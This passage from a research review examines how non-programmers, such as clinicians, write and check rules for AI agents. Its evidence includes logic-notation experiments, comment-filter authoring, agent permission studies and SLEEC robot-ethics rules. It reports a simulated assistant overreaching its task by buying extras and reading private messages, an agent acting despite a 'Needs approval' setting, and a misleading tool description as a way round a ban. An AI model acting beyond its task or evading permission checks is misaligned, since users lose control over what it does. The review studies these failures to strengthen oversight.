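This seems to conflict with the capture-the-flag experiment, where the format made no significant difference, but the experiments differed in what people read and what they had to do. Siu and colleagues' English version translated the formula piece by piece, so readers still had to combine the pieces, whereas a property pattern replaces the whole formula with one idea, such as one event coming before another. Readers in capture the flag also had to work out whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win, and no notation could do that for them, even if they understood the specification perfectly.

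In a companion experiment, the differences were large when people wrote the rules. For *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic, event processing language* (2019), Czepa, Amiri and colleagues gave 215 computer science students in Vienna five rules from lending, medicine and building renovation. The hospital rule required screening before stomach surgery, allowed one of two surgical techniques but not both, and required nursing afterwards. Three experts independently graded how well each student's version captured the meaning.

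| Average grade for meaning | Temporal logic | Event-processing language | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's students | 28% | 38% | 50% |
| Master's students | 31% | 50% | 47% |
| Students with at least a year of industry work | 31% | 44% | 49% |

The bachelor's students scored 22 points higher with patterns than with temporal logic. This is a very large effect, about 1.4 standard deviations, but the pattern group still earned only half the available marks. The more advanced students did about as well with the event-processing language as with patterns, which suggests that the advantage of patterns over other notations depends on the reader's background. Clinicians have a different background from both groups, so the advantage could be larger or smaller for them.

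Confidence was again a poor predictor of correctness. Among the master's students, 46% of those who used temporal logic believed their answers were correct, compared with 44% of those who used the event-processing language, even though the second group's grades were much higher. Expert graders were more reliable but slow. They took about half a year, alongside their other work, to assess roughly a thousand answers. A hospital that relies on specialists to check every rule would therefore have to greatly reduce the number of rules or employ many more specialists.

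### Worked examples alongside the text

Developers can show readers what a rule does in particular cases instead of rewording it. *Talking Tests* (Ricca, Torchiano and colleagues, 2007) studied this approach with Fit tables, an older format similar to Gherkin's example tables. Each row lists some inputs and the result the software should produce.

The participants were 15 master's students in computer science at the University of Trento. Each received six requirements for a library system, three as text only and three as text with a Fit table, and answered one question about each requirement. The researchers had put ambiguities into the text, based on ones they had met in a real project.

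In one question, the library computes a new member's number from the date of birth and the length of the name. The text doesn't specify whether a birth year of '93 counts as 93 or 1993, so the answer could be 91 or 1991. A table of other members' dates and numbers can show which is meant. Six of the eight students with the table gave the correct answer, 1991, compared with none of the seven without it.

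| | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text with Fit table | 27 | 18 | 60% |
| Text only | 8 | 37 | 18% |

The odds of a correct answer were about seven times higher with a table, although on two of the six questions, students with and without the table did about equally well. The overall significance test for correctness (p = 0.000075) overstates the certainty because it treats all 90 answers as independent, when they came from only 15 people. Students took 8 minutes 23 seconds per question with tables and 7 minutes 48 seconds without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

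Later experiments support the general result. *Using acceptance tests as a support for clarifying requirements* (Ricca, Torchiano and colleagues) describes two experiments with students in Trento and Turin, which again found that acceptance tests improved understanding without significant extra effort. *Are fit tables really talking?* (Ricca, 2008) reports three experiments in which developers changed existing software. Fit tables made their changes more correct, but the benefit varied substantially with experience. *Guidelines on the use of Fit tables in software maintenance tasks* (Ricca, 2008) draws on eight experiments and reports that the tables help more when developers are more experienced and when requirements are complex.

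Clinicians could be at a disadvantage if the experience that matters is in programming. But part of what matters may be experience in thinking about unusual cases, which a pharmacist has in her own field. These experiments can't separate the two kinds of experience.

Another difference is that Ricca and colleagues' students used the table to learn what the requirement's writer wanted, while the pharmacist already knows what she wants and needs to find out what the rule will do. A table could help her too, provided a program fills in the results by running the actual rule. If the developer fills them in by hand, the table shows only what the developer believes the rule does.

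### What the pharmacist would have to judge

None of these experiments set out to test clinicians, and only Siu and colleagues' participants were mostly people without relevant training. The tasks also differ from each other and from hers:

| Experiment | What participants judged | Closest task for the pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues | Whether every plan that obeys a specification wins | Whether the agent's rules together prevent every unsafe refill |
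| Greenman and colleagues, translation into English | What a formula means | What a machine-readable rule means |
| Greenman and colleagues, single runs | Whether one run obeys a formula | Whether the rule would stop one particular refill |
| Ricca and colleagues | What a requirement implies for a new case | What the rule does with a request she hasn't seen before |

The first task is the hardest because it covers every possible run, and it is the one she is least suited to. Software can do much of it if someone has listed the harms to prevent. She probably shares the bias towards acceptance, since it appeared in people with and without training and in tasks of very different difficulty. The exact scores and effect sizes probably don't apply to her, because they depend on the games, formulas and students involved.

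In every row of the table, the reader has to work out what a rule or specification means before judging anything. The pharmacist could skip this step if a program applied the rule to example runs and she judged only the outcomes. None of the experiments tested this, but Siu and colleagues recommend a similar approach, showing example runs next to the specification. They also suggest letting people choose among several specifications instead of asking whether one is valid, and training reviewers to look for violations as auditors are trained to do.

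If the program shows her the rule's decision and prompts her to agree or disagree, she may simply accept it. It would be safer to describe the run and have her decide what the agent should do before showing her the rule's decision.

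## Experiments on writing rules, examples and prompts

Besides checking rules that other people drafted, the pharmacist may have to draft some herself. Writing rules is probably harder, since people in Greenman's study made about twice as many errors writing formulas as reading them. Labels, keyword rules and ordinary prose avoid formulas. In a few experiments, researchers measured how well the results worked when people without programming experience used these formats.

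### Three ways to build the same filter

Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, compared labels, rules and prompts. Their 37 participants knew little about programming, and most were undergraduates at two American universities. They imagined that they ran a YouTube channel, that their videos about gun control had gone viral, and that they needed to filter the comments. Each participant first marked 100 real comments as "keep" or "remove". The researchers later compared each filter's decisions with its author's marks, an unusually direct test of how well a filter matches its author's intent.

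Participants then built a filter in three ways, in random order, with 15 minutes for each:

- **Labels.** The participant marked more comments, and a simple statistical classifier learned from them. The program asked about the comments it was least certain of.
- **Rules.** The participant listed words and phrases. A rule could require a match from each of two lists, such as insults and political parties, and could make an exception for a third list. A language model suggested similar phrases.
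- **Prompts.** The participant described a kind of unwanted comment in prose, with examples if they wished, and GPT-4 decided which comments fitted the description.

Precision is the share of removed comments that the participant wanted to remove. Recall is the share of unwanted comments that the filter removed. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the refill agent's checker had low recall, dangerous refills would get through. If it had low precision, many of the refills it blocked would be harmless.

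| Difference after 15 minutes, in percentage points | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts minus labels | +7.4 | +20.5 | +14.1 | −0.3 |
| Prompts minus rules | −2.3 | +23.2 | +10.5 | +0.1 |
| Rules minus labels | +9.7 | −2.7 | +3.6 | −0.4 |

Prompts had the best F1, mainly because of their higher recall. Both advantages were statistically significant, as was the higher precision of rules over labels. Rules had lower recall than prompts because participants had to think of the insults they wanted to block, while GPT-4 could recognise many that nobody had listed. Violence was even harder to capture in a word list, because participants knew what they meant by it but couldn't say which words would indicate it.

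Prompts had much better recall than rules but about the same accuracy, meaning the share of all 100 comments that the filter decided correctly. Participants wanted to remove 35 of their 100 comments on average, so the 23.2-point recall advantage meant that prompts removed about 8 more unwanted comments. For accuracy to stay about the same, they must also have removed about 8 more comments that the participant wanted to keep. These estimates are rough because the number of unwanted comments varied between participants. Still, they imply that prompts were better only for someone who minds a missed comment more than a wrongly removed one. A pharmacist would surely accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses with opioids, but might not with insulin.

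The experiment also can't separate the effect of the format from that of the program that processed it. Participants' prompts went to GPT-4, which was trained on a vast amount of text, while their labels went to a much simpler classifier. A strong language model given the same labels might have removed much of the difference. The comparison is still useful to someone choosing among three complete tools, but it doesn't establish that people express themselves better in prose than through examples.

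### Why the gains levelled off

On average, the prompt filters reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes. The rule filters kept improving, so the prompt filters' F1 lead shrank from 15.5 points at five minutes to 13.3 at ten and 10.5 at fifteen. After an hour, the lead might have been smaller or gone.

Participants then mostly added new categories of unwanted comments. They narrowed their existing descriptions less often because narrowing took more thought. Adding a category can raise recall, but it doesn't stop the existing categories from removing harmless comments, so precision stayed flat or fell slightly after the first few minutes.

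When participants did try to narrow a prompt, they often failed. One couldn't get the model to distinguish a threat from a comment that merely used the word "shoot" or "kill". Another pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, but the filter still let it through. A third never found out why the filter had removed "Jessica is the best". With keyword rules, participants could see which phrase had triggered a removal, although they couldn't always fix the rule without creating a new mistake.

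Some participants borrowed from the other formats when writing prompts. They listed insults to limit the model to those words and their variants, or pasted in comments that the filter had misjudged. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues therefore suggest combining the formats, for instance by having a language model propose a prompt based on a few labels.

GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones would probably handle "shoot" and "kill" better. But a better model can't supply a distinction that its user hasn't worked out, such as when a professional rule should have an exception. A pharmacist who has banned unapproved refills of controlled drugs could easily add a ban on dangerous combinations. She would have to think harder to say when a dying patient's morphine should be an exception.

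### When people preferred each method

Participants found labelling easiest when they could recognise an unwanted comment but not describe what was wrong with it. They also rated labelling less mentally demanding and less frustrating than the other methods. They liked prompts when they had a clear, general preference, such as no hate speech, and rules when they wanted to avoid a specific topic. One participant said she would use rules to hide news of a bombing that had affected her personally. Participants also ranked the methods for real use, but had no significant overall favourite.

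Labelling comments frustrated people who already knew what they wanted to remove. One participant wanted to remove calls for violence but could not find any to label. Similarly, a pharmacist would have no examples to label for a hazard that has never occurred at her clinic. Another participant worried that if the unwanted comments all mentioned Texas, the program would learn to remove comments about Texas.

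The refill rule is most like the case where participants preferred rules. The pharmacist knows exactly what she wants to block, and she doesn't need a list of words because the clinic's records state whether a drug is controlled. "Be considerate with anxious patients" is closer to the preferences that participants found easier to express in prompts or labels. The results otherwise carry over only loosely, because a comment filter judges one piece of text at a time and takes no actions, so participants didn't have to write rules about approvals or the order of steps.

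### Letting a model ask the questions

A language model can look for gaps in a specification by asking the author questions. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 388 participants on three tasks: predicting which online articles a person would like to read, when they think it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text they would accept as e-mail addresses.

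Some participants answered yes-or-no questions from GPT-4, some answered open-ended ones, and some judged edge cases that GPT-4 generated. Others wrote a prompt. For the article task, two more groups labelled existing articles. Everyone had up to five minutes and then judged a set of new cases. GPT-4 predicted those judgements from what each participant had written.

If GPT-4 put the probability of a "yes" at 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the participant did say yes and 0.2 when the participant said no. Let p(t) be the average score based on what participants had written after t minutes, so that p(0) is the score with no information about them. The main measure was the area under the curve of improvement,

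∫₀⁵ [p(t) − p(0)] dt

which the researchers calculated from minute-by-minute scores. It gives credit for learning a person's preferences quickly as well as accurately.

Model-led questioning beat user-written prompts in seven of ten settings on this measure, and in six of ten on improvement alone. Yes-or-no questions beat prompts in all three tasks, though the difference was not statistically significant in the moral task. In the article task, questioning also did significantly better than both kinds of labelling. Participants generally found it no more mentally demanding than writing a prompt. The evidence is encouraging but limited, partly because most groups had only 20 to 30 people.

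The written prompts failed in ways that matter more for safety rules. In the e-mail task, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with people's prompts than with no information. The difference could be due to chance, but some participants clearly misdescribed their own preferences. One wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk but later accepted one ending in .edu.

People also overestimated how much their prompts covered. On a seven-point scale, participants in the article task rated their coverage at 5.3 before they saw the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. In the moral task, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. People who write safety rules could use test cases to check their coverage with little effort. After the pharmacist writes the refill rule, a model might generate a question for her: "You approved 30 tablets and the patient now wants 60. Should the agent send them?" The question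 may never have occurred to her, but she can answer it in seconds.

The model's questions could also steer the person who answers them. Li and colleagues tested for this by comparing the final judgements of people who had talked to the model with those of people who had written prompts, and found no shift. A more likely problem at the clinic is that the model never asks about local practices it doesn't know about, such as approval by phone.

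These results come from a 2023 model, so they support the idea but are weak evidence of how large the benefit would be today. Newer models may ask better questions, but they may also infer more from a short prompt, which would leave less for the questions to add.

Later researchers have tried to improve the questions themselves. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) starts from a complete user profile, generates questions whose answers are in the profile, and then deletes those answers one at a time. The researchers train a model to reverse this process by asking for the missing information, and they report that this makes it considerably better at eliciting preferences. But the preferences used in training already exist in the profile, while a pharmacist may have to form hers when she hears the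 question.

A good question is also useless if the system ignores the answer. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), an assistant faces three decisions in each of six scenarios, one of which is about a smart lock, and asks the participant about two of the decisions. Some of its responses then contradict an answer the participant gave. Because the responses consist of prewritten paragraphs, the study can test how people react to the questions and contradictions, but not how well a model would use the answers.

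### How agents ask for permission

With agents, the most common question is whether to allow the next action. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined 21 proposed systems that let individual users limit what an agent does, and five commercial agents: two versions of Claude, two of ChatGPT, and Codex.

In six of the proposals, users write their rules in ordinary language. Five others use the request or its context to predict what the user would permit, so the user writes no rules. Michael and Roesner looked for three desirable features: little work for the user, rules with a formal basis, and enforcement that does not depend on an AI model's judgement. No proposal fully combined all three. AgentSpec gives users the most freedom because they can write their own code, but that wouldn't help most pharmacists.

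The commercial agents mostly asked users to approve actions one by one. The usual alternative was having a second model review the actions, often with little user control. Settings did not always work as labelled. In one test, the researchers set a tool in Claude to "Needs approval", but Claude created an e-mail draft without asking. They tested these products in May and June 2026, so some of this behaviour may have changed.

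People may stop reading requests if they receive them constantly, and those who rely on a reviewing model may not know what it lets through. Rules the user sets in advance seem like a good way to avoid both problems.

### An experiment with standing rules

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether permission rules written by users protect them better. The 113 participants lived in the United States and worked outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of e-mail, travel to the airport and evening plans. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were part of the assigned task, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the task, which Yan calls overreach, and included buying a $25 lounge pass, posting publicly about the trip and reading the user's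 private messages.

One group approved or denied every action. In the automated-review group, a model had allowed eight of the actions beforehand and referred the other ten to the participant. The third group set a standing rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Each rule allowed such actions automatically, required the agent to ask first, or prohibited them. Five harmless actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, fit none of the categories and ran automatically for this group.

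| | Approve each action | Automated review | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach requests that participants approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who set their own rules had the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than people with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the gap with per-action approval remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

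The main reason is that most rules left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The assistant attempted overreach 245 times in this group. Under the rules, 199 of these attempts needed the participant's decision, and participants approved 133. Another 15 went ahead under "allow" rules, so participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions the assistant carried out.

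Choosing "ask" was often reasonable. "Spending money" covered both the airport ride the task required and the lounge pass nobody had requested, so "allow" and "never" would each have been wrong for one of them. Participants had judged two example actions in each category before setting their rules. In 66 of 140 cases they judged the two differently, so no single rule could have matched both answers. More specific rules might have led to fewer "ask" choices.

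But people also chose "ask" when they seemed to have a firm view. In 22 cases they answered "allow" to both examples or "never" to both, but they set the matching rule in only 11 of them. In the private-information category, for example, every action was overreach. If all 35 participants had chosen "never" there, their group would have blocked 54% of all overreach, as much as the automated-review group, without blocking any action the task required. But they couldn't have known that when they set the rule.

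It is less clear why people who had written a rule approved so many of the assistant's requests. Those who received requests may have been more permissive, since anyone who chose "never" for a category received no requests in it. But this can't be the whole explanation. Even if we count all 46 overreach attempts that never reached a participant as refusals, the approval rate is still 54% (133 of 245), compared with 40% for people asked to approve each action. The smaller number of requests can't explain it either, because the automated-review group received about as few and approved 46%. Perhaps people who had written a rule saw each request as a sign that the system was under control. Yan didn't ask participants for their reasons, so this is a guess.

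In the automated review, the reviewing model flagged all seven overreach actions, but the participants then approved nearly half of them. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all the overreach, but also 3 of the 11 required actions.

Yan's paper is a single-author preprint, and participants spent about 11 minutes on a script with no real money or messages at stake. People might hesitate longer over a real $25. Yan first assigned participants at random, but later recruited more people only for the rules group. This probably didn't cause the result, since the gaps were larger among the 94 people originally recruited (25.0 points with per-action approval and 19.0 with automated review). But only 16 of those people had set rules, so these estimates are imprecise. The study is decent evidence that broad "ask" rules can fail to protect people, but weak evidence about rules with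 more detail or more serious consequences.

### A correct rule and an unrequested action

Suppose a user wants the assistant to check before it spends money, and sets the rule to "ask". The assistant offers a lounge pass, the user clicks "Allow", and the assistant buys it. The rule matched the user's intent and the assistant obeyed it, but by Yan's standard the rule had no protective effect, because the purchase was outside the task.

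This may be a poor standard, because someone who approves $12 of travel insurance may want travel insurance. All 31 people in the rules group who received a request to call the airport approved it. But participants also approved 24 of the 56 requests for overreach of a kind they had earlier said the assistant should "never" do, which is harder to explain this way. They may have changed their minds after seeing the details or clicked too quickly, and the data can't show which.

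The objection is weaker at a clinic, where the person who approves a refill is not the one who takes the drug. If a pharmacist carelessly approves oxycodone, we can't defend that as a preference about her own life.

The refill rule is an "ask" rule, so even a perfect checker can guarantee only that a pharmacist gave her approval. The patient's safety also depends on how carefully she reviews each request. She has training, legal responsibility and the patient's records, so she should do far better than Yan's participants, but she might face a hundred similar requests in a day. The clinic could reduce this burden with rules that settle the clear cases in advance, such as one refusing any refill that exceeds a fixed maximum dose. It should also measure how often pharmacists approve requests they would reject on closer inspection, because the agent complies with the refill rule even when the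 approval is a mistake.

Careless approvals become more dangerous when a program learns from them. Yan suggests that after a user repeatedly approves messages to the same recipient, the system could propose a standing permission for that recipient and ask the user to confirm it. The confirmation matters because if a learner such as AutoSpec treated the clicks of Yan's rules group as correct labels, it would classify most of the overreach as acceptable. Michael and Roesner found two proposals that update their policies from such decisions without letting users prevent or reverse the update. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or withdraw permissions.

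### Applying a rule to unfamiliar tools

One advantage of broad categories is that they can cover workarounds. If the clinic blocks only the refill tool, the agent can e-mail the order instead, but a rule about "sending or publishing information" should cover the e-mail tool as well. To apply such a rule, a program needs information about what each tool can do. Yan's 18 actions had fixed categories that a researcher had checked, so categorization errors could not affect the experiment. A separate test measured how well a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, could assign the categories.

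Yan collected 538 tools from 36 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to find and call tools. Three people labelled 120 of these tools, including many difficult ones, by what each could do, how sensitive its data was, and whether it affected anyone besides the user. Yan gave the model only each tool's name, description and list of inputs. Yan used 20 of the labelled tools to refine the model's instructions and the other 100 to test the model.

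The model correctly identified the main action for 90% of the test tools, but the full set of actions for only 69%. The difference matters because a tool that mainly reads records may also be able to delete them. Simpler methods did worse. On all 120 tools, keyword search found the full set for 43%, compared with 72.5% for the model.

Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The model's errors would have let through 14% of the tools the rule should have blocked, and blocked 4% of the tools it should have allowed. When the system referred uncertain cases to the user, the share that got through without review fell to 11%, but the share of harmless tools it needlessly blocked or referred rose to 7%. The improvement was modest because the model was confident about many of its mistakes. The model was also inconsistent, giving five of ten difficult tools different action labels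 when Yan classified each tool ten times.

These error rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary tools, since Yan chose difficult ones on purpose. But an agent needs only one route around a ban. If five of its tools can send information and the model misses each with a probability of 14%, independently of the others, the chance that it misses at least one is

1 − 0.86⁵ ≈ 53%

A clinic with a dozen tools can avoid this risk by having someone label them all by hand, but that is much harder for a general assistant that finds new tools while it works. Yan also tested only honest descriptions, and someone trying to get past a ban could write a misleading one.

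Even with correct labels, the pharmacist couldn't ban the tool that e-mails orders for oxycodone without also stopping the appointment reminders it sends. The system labels each tool once and doesn't check what the agent does with it each time. To block only the order, the checker would have to read the e-mail.

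## Workshops and case studies with professionals

Most people in the experiments so far were students or members of the public. Lawyers, ethicists and doctors have also written specifications for robots, therapists for chatbots, and physicians for tests of medical answers. These professionals were better suited to writing specifications than the participants in the experiments, but most of their projects had no proper comparison group, and in several the professionals also co-authored the paper.

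### From a principle to a rule

The most developed method comes from Calinescu and colleagues, who work on SLEEC, the rule language built on "when", "then" and "unless". They illustrate the method with the ALMI project's care robot, which supports people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home.

Before a mixed group of experts and users can turn principles into proxies and then into rules, the developers list what the robot can sense and do, because that determines which principles matter. A camera raises privacy concerns even if the engineers installed it only to detect falls. The ALMI project chose two uses with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona: helping to cook a pasta dish, and calling for help after a fall or a fire. The principles of beneficence (doing good) and autonomy then suggested abilities that the cooking task did not need, such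 as noticing that it is mealtime, checking whether the user is busy, and postponing a reminder.

If a rule requires something the robot can't do, the group has to add the ability, change the rule or cancel the project. Calinescu and colleagues consider cancellation a good outcome when no combination of abilities and rules works. They have no criterion for deciding when a set of rules is complete, and they list this as an open problem.

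The choice of proxy can be wrong even if every later step is correct. The fall rule used the user's assent as the proxy for autonomy, so its first version treated an unconscious person like one who refuses help.

### Working out a conflict

The same fall rule conflicts with the smoke-alarm rule if the alarm sounds one minute after the fall. A short calculation shows which other alarm times cause a conflict. Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and does not assent to a call. In the published table of rules, the robot must then not call for help for four minutes. (The paper's prose gives three minutes, but the table contains the actual rule.) If a smoke alarm sounds at minute a, the robot must call between minute a and minute a + 2. It can obey both rules only if this period extends beyond the end of the ban:

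a + 2 > 4

An alarm therefore causes a conflict if it sounds in the first two minutes after the fall, but not later. For example, if it sounds at minute 3, the robot can call between minutes 4 and 5.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute. The condition becomes a + 2 > 1, which is true for every alarm that follows the fall, so this conflict disappears. Any ban shorter than two minutes would have the same effect.

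The shorter ban can still conflict with the smoke rule if the alarm comes first. Suppose the alarm sounds, the robot waits for 90 seconds, and then the user falls and refuses help. The robot has 30 seconds left to call about the fire, but it must not call anyone for the next minute. A robot that always calls as soon as the alarm sounds would avoid this problem, but the smoke rule allows it to wait.

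Rules can be bad even when they don't conflict. If the alarm sounds just after the fall, the revised rules make the robot wait up to a minute before reporting a fire, because the user declined help with the fall. An exception for fires would surely be closer to the group's intent. Calinescu and colleagues do give the smoke alarm priority in the program that checks the robot's actions, but not in the revised rules, so a lawyer who reviewed only the rules would not know about it.

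### Other faults that a checker can find

Let R be a set of rules and L(R) the set of all runs that obey every rule in R. The SLEEC tools translate the rules into logic and ask what L(R) contains:

| Fault | What is true of the rules |
|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | Every run that triggers a certain rule breaks some rule |
| Situational conflict | After some sequence of events, every possible continuation breaks a rule |
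| Redundancy | Removing a certain rule leaves L(R) unchanged |
| Insufficiency | L(R) contains a run with a harm that the rules should prevent |
| Over-restriction | L(R) contains no run that achieves something the system is for |

The fall and smoke rules are in situational conflict because they clash only if the two events happen close together. The ban on calling for help for an unconscious person is an over-restriction.

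Redundancy is less serious but can cause mistakes later. In an example with a dressing robot, one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, unless the user is underdressed. Two other rules require it to issue a signal as soon as it receives such a request, and to open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal. These two rules make the first redundant. If someone later changes the 20 minutes to 45 but forgets the first rule, the robot will still have to open the curtains within 30 minutes unless the user is underdressed.

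Someone has to list the harms and purposes before the tool can test for insufficiency and over-restriction. It can show that the rules permit a listed harm and produce a run in which that harm occurs, but it can't identify harms that nobody thought of.

### Nine systems and 233 rules

In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) used their method, N-Check, to run these checks on rules for nine systems. These included the ALMI robot, a drone that looks for tree diseases, a robot that directs patients through emergency triage, and a system that monitors whether drivers are paying attention.

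An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote the rules. For each system, one or two technical people worked with one to four non-technical people. They wrote 15 to 39 rules per system, 233 in total, and met to review them by hand. After this review, N-Check's developers ran the tool and went through the results with the writers, who decided which reported faults were genuine.

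| Fault | Judged genuine | Judged spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | 0 | 0 |
| Situational conflict | 20 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 8 | 0 |
| Insufficiency | 38 | 6 |
| Over-restriction | 2 | 0 |

These add up to 68 genuine faults, although the paper's abstract gives 62 and its table of repairs covers 63. The discrepancy doesn't affect the main result that careful professionals missed dozens of faults in their own rules.

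Each conflict involved two or three rules and arose only in particular circumstances. The driver-monitoring system had eight conflicts among its 28 rules, which form 378 pairs and 3,276 groups of three. Even an expert cannot check that many combinations by reading.

The authors' judgement mattered most for insufficiency. For example, they debated whether letting patients disconnect their health-monitoring sensors is harmful. A logical tool can show that the rules allow this, but only people can decide whether the rules should. All six spurious results came from overly general descriptions of harms.

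The groups made 87 changes to their rules to repair the faults. Of these changes, 60% added a rule, 23% refined one, 10% deleted one and 7% merged rules. This suggests that the main problem was missing rules rather than badly worded ones. The groups also defined 15 new events or measures, meaning things the system would have to do or detect. One fault in the driver-monitoring rules was too complex to resolve in the session.

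This is strong evidence that automated checks find real faults, because whether two rules conflict is a matter of logic, not opinion. But the people who judged the diagnoses understandable were co-authors of the paper. Feng, Townsend and colleagues kept these judges separate from the method's developers, which helps, but the judges still had an interest in its success. The study also had no control group. Building and evaluating the nine cases took around 140 hours, or about 36 minutes per rule.

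### More coverage, more conflicts

A small follow-up experiment suggests that groups can avoid conflicts simply by writing fewer rules. In *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso et al., 2024), a philosopher and a psychologist wrote rules without guidance for an app that tracks patients with chronic lung disease. Their rules contained no conflicts or redundancies. A lawyer and a doctor wrote rules for a robot that helps people with dementia, using the SLEEC process, which made them consider every ability of the system against every principle. Their 57 rules had 34 faults, most of them conflicts, and were too many to check by hand.

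The unguided pair had covered fewer of their system's abilities. A set of 57 rules contains 1,596 pairs that could conflict, so better coverage makes consistency much harder. The two pairs of participants then swapped systems and used the full process with automated checks. They resolved every fault the tool found, within three rounds on average, but needed at least twice as long as the guided pair had without the tool. The experiment can't show how large these effects would be elsewhere, because it involved only two pairs, used two different systems and had co-authors as participants.

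The same paper addresses a weakness in the earlier checks, which treat the names in a rule as meaningless symbols. If one rule makes a system mute its notifications when the battery is low, and another makes it send a warning at the same moment, people see the conflict immediately, but the tool treats muting and warning as unrelated events. For the refill agent, the tool would also accept a run in which a pharmacist approves and refuses the same request at the same time, unless someone has stated that the two exclude each other.

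The researchers had a language model suggest such relations for the nine systems. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist reviewed 103 suggestions and accepted 53. The review took them 4 to 30 minutes per system. With the accepted relations, the tool found 13 more faults. Six were vacuous conflicts, a kind the researchers had not found in the first study. A report of "no conflicts" therefore depends on how much information the tool has about what the words mean.

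### Is the language accessible?

The SLEEC papers repeatedly describe the language as accessible to people without a technical background. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) cites four papers for this, all by overlapping groups of researchers who developed the language and its tools. But it also reports that participants found writing in the language "challenging and time-consuming", in what appear to be the same sessions that produced the 233 rules. They forgot to define events, used the wrong data types and mistyped names, and the tool didn't show them where the mistakes were. The paper reports 40 faults in these sessions, another count that doesn't match the original study.

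Kolyakov and colleagues added automatic completion and error checking, and removed irrelevant details from the tool's explanations. They tested the new explanations with a philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer. Each person resolved one conflict and one case of insufficiency with the old version, and one of each with the new version on different systems.

All four participants were faster with the new version on both tasks. The average time fell from 4.3 to 2.2, apparently in minutes. Times also varied widely between participants. The doctor resolved the ALMI conflict in 1.5 minutes with the old version, faster than the engineer and the philosopher did with the new one (about 2.4 minutes each). The study did not measure whether the repaired rules were what the participants wanted.

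These studies show that a lawyer or a doctor can write SLEEC rules and act on a tool's explanations, at least with the tool's developers nearby, but not that a pharmacist, say, could do so alone. The evidence comes from at most about a dozen people, and the same professions and systems appear in several papers. A better test would be to recruit outsiders, have them write rules, and compare what the rules prescribe in new cases with what the outsiders themselves would decide. None of the studies did this, so although they provide good evidence about the rules' consistency, they provide very little about whether the rules match their writers' intent.

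### Therapists and lawyers write chatbot policies

Professionals can write their rules in prose instead of the formal language if a model reads them. For *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2026) first observed 19 workshops that OpenAI and outside researchers ran between January and April 2024. Nine clinical mental health experts sorted examples of what users might ask a chatbot, then drafted and voted on rules for its replies.

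The experts had no model that followed their rules, so they could not see what effects the rules had. One pointed out that a rule may have "an unanticipated consequence you don't realize". They also spent a lot of time on exact wording, much as software teams do when they start writing Gherkin too early. They made better progress with concrete conversations. After reading one in which a user mentioned dark thoughts, an expert proposed that the model ask how severe the thoughts were, how long they had lasted and what support the person had.

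The researchers then built PolicyPad, a shared document in which a group writes a policy while each member tests it on a language model in a private panel. The tool supplies example conversations. If the group edits one of the model's replies, a second model suggests a policy statement that would produce a similar reply.

Ten mental-health experts and 12 legal experts tested PolicyPad in eight groups. Five of the 22 had also taken part in the earlier workshops. Each group spent 25 minutes with PolicyPad and 25 minutes with a plainer editor, which had the same model in a side panel but no built-in conversations or suggestions. They wrote about the chatbot's tone with one tool and about firm limits on its behaviour with the other, and the researchers varied the order.

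The main measure was novelty. A statement counted as novel if it added something missing from OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution for Claude and a set of principles from earlier workshops with lawyers. GPT-4.1 made a first selection, and two members of the research team made the final decisions.

| | PolicyPad | Plain editor |
|---|---|---|
| Novel statements | 40 | 10 |
| Share of all statements | 51.9% | 18.2% |
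| Median rating by other experts for important content | 4 out of 5 | 4 out of 5 |
| Median rating by other experts for agreement | 4 out of 5 | 4 out of 5 |

These percentages imply about 77 statements with PolicyPad and 55 with the plain editor. Many of the novel ones seem useful. One legal group wanted the model to answer questions about what a user *can* do but to refer the user to a lawyer for questions about what they *should* do. Two mental-health groups recommended motivational interviewing, a counselling technique, but not for people at high risk. People in the comment-filter experiment struggled to add exceptions like this to their prompts.

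### Why novelty is not accuracy

The novelty of a policy statement does not show whether it is right. If OpenAI has already published a rule about directing people in danger to emergency services, the same rule written by a therapist would not count as novel, even though leaving it out could lead to a death. A harmful rule would count as novel if no company had published it.

It is also hard to judge what is new. Before discussing their differences, the two researchers agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.41, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

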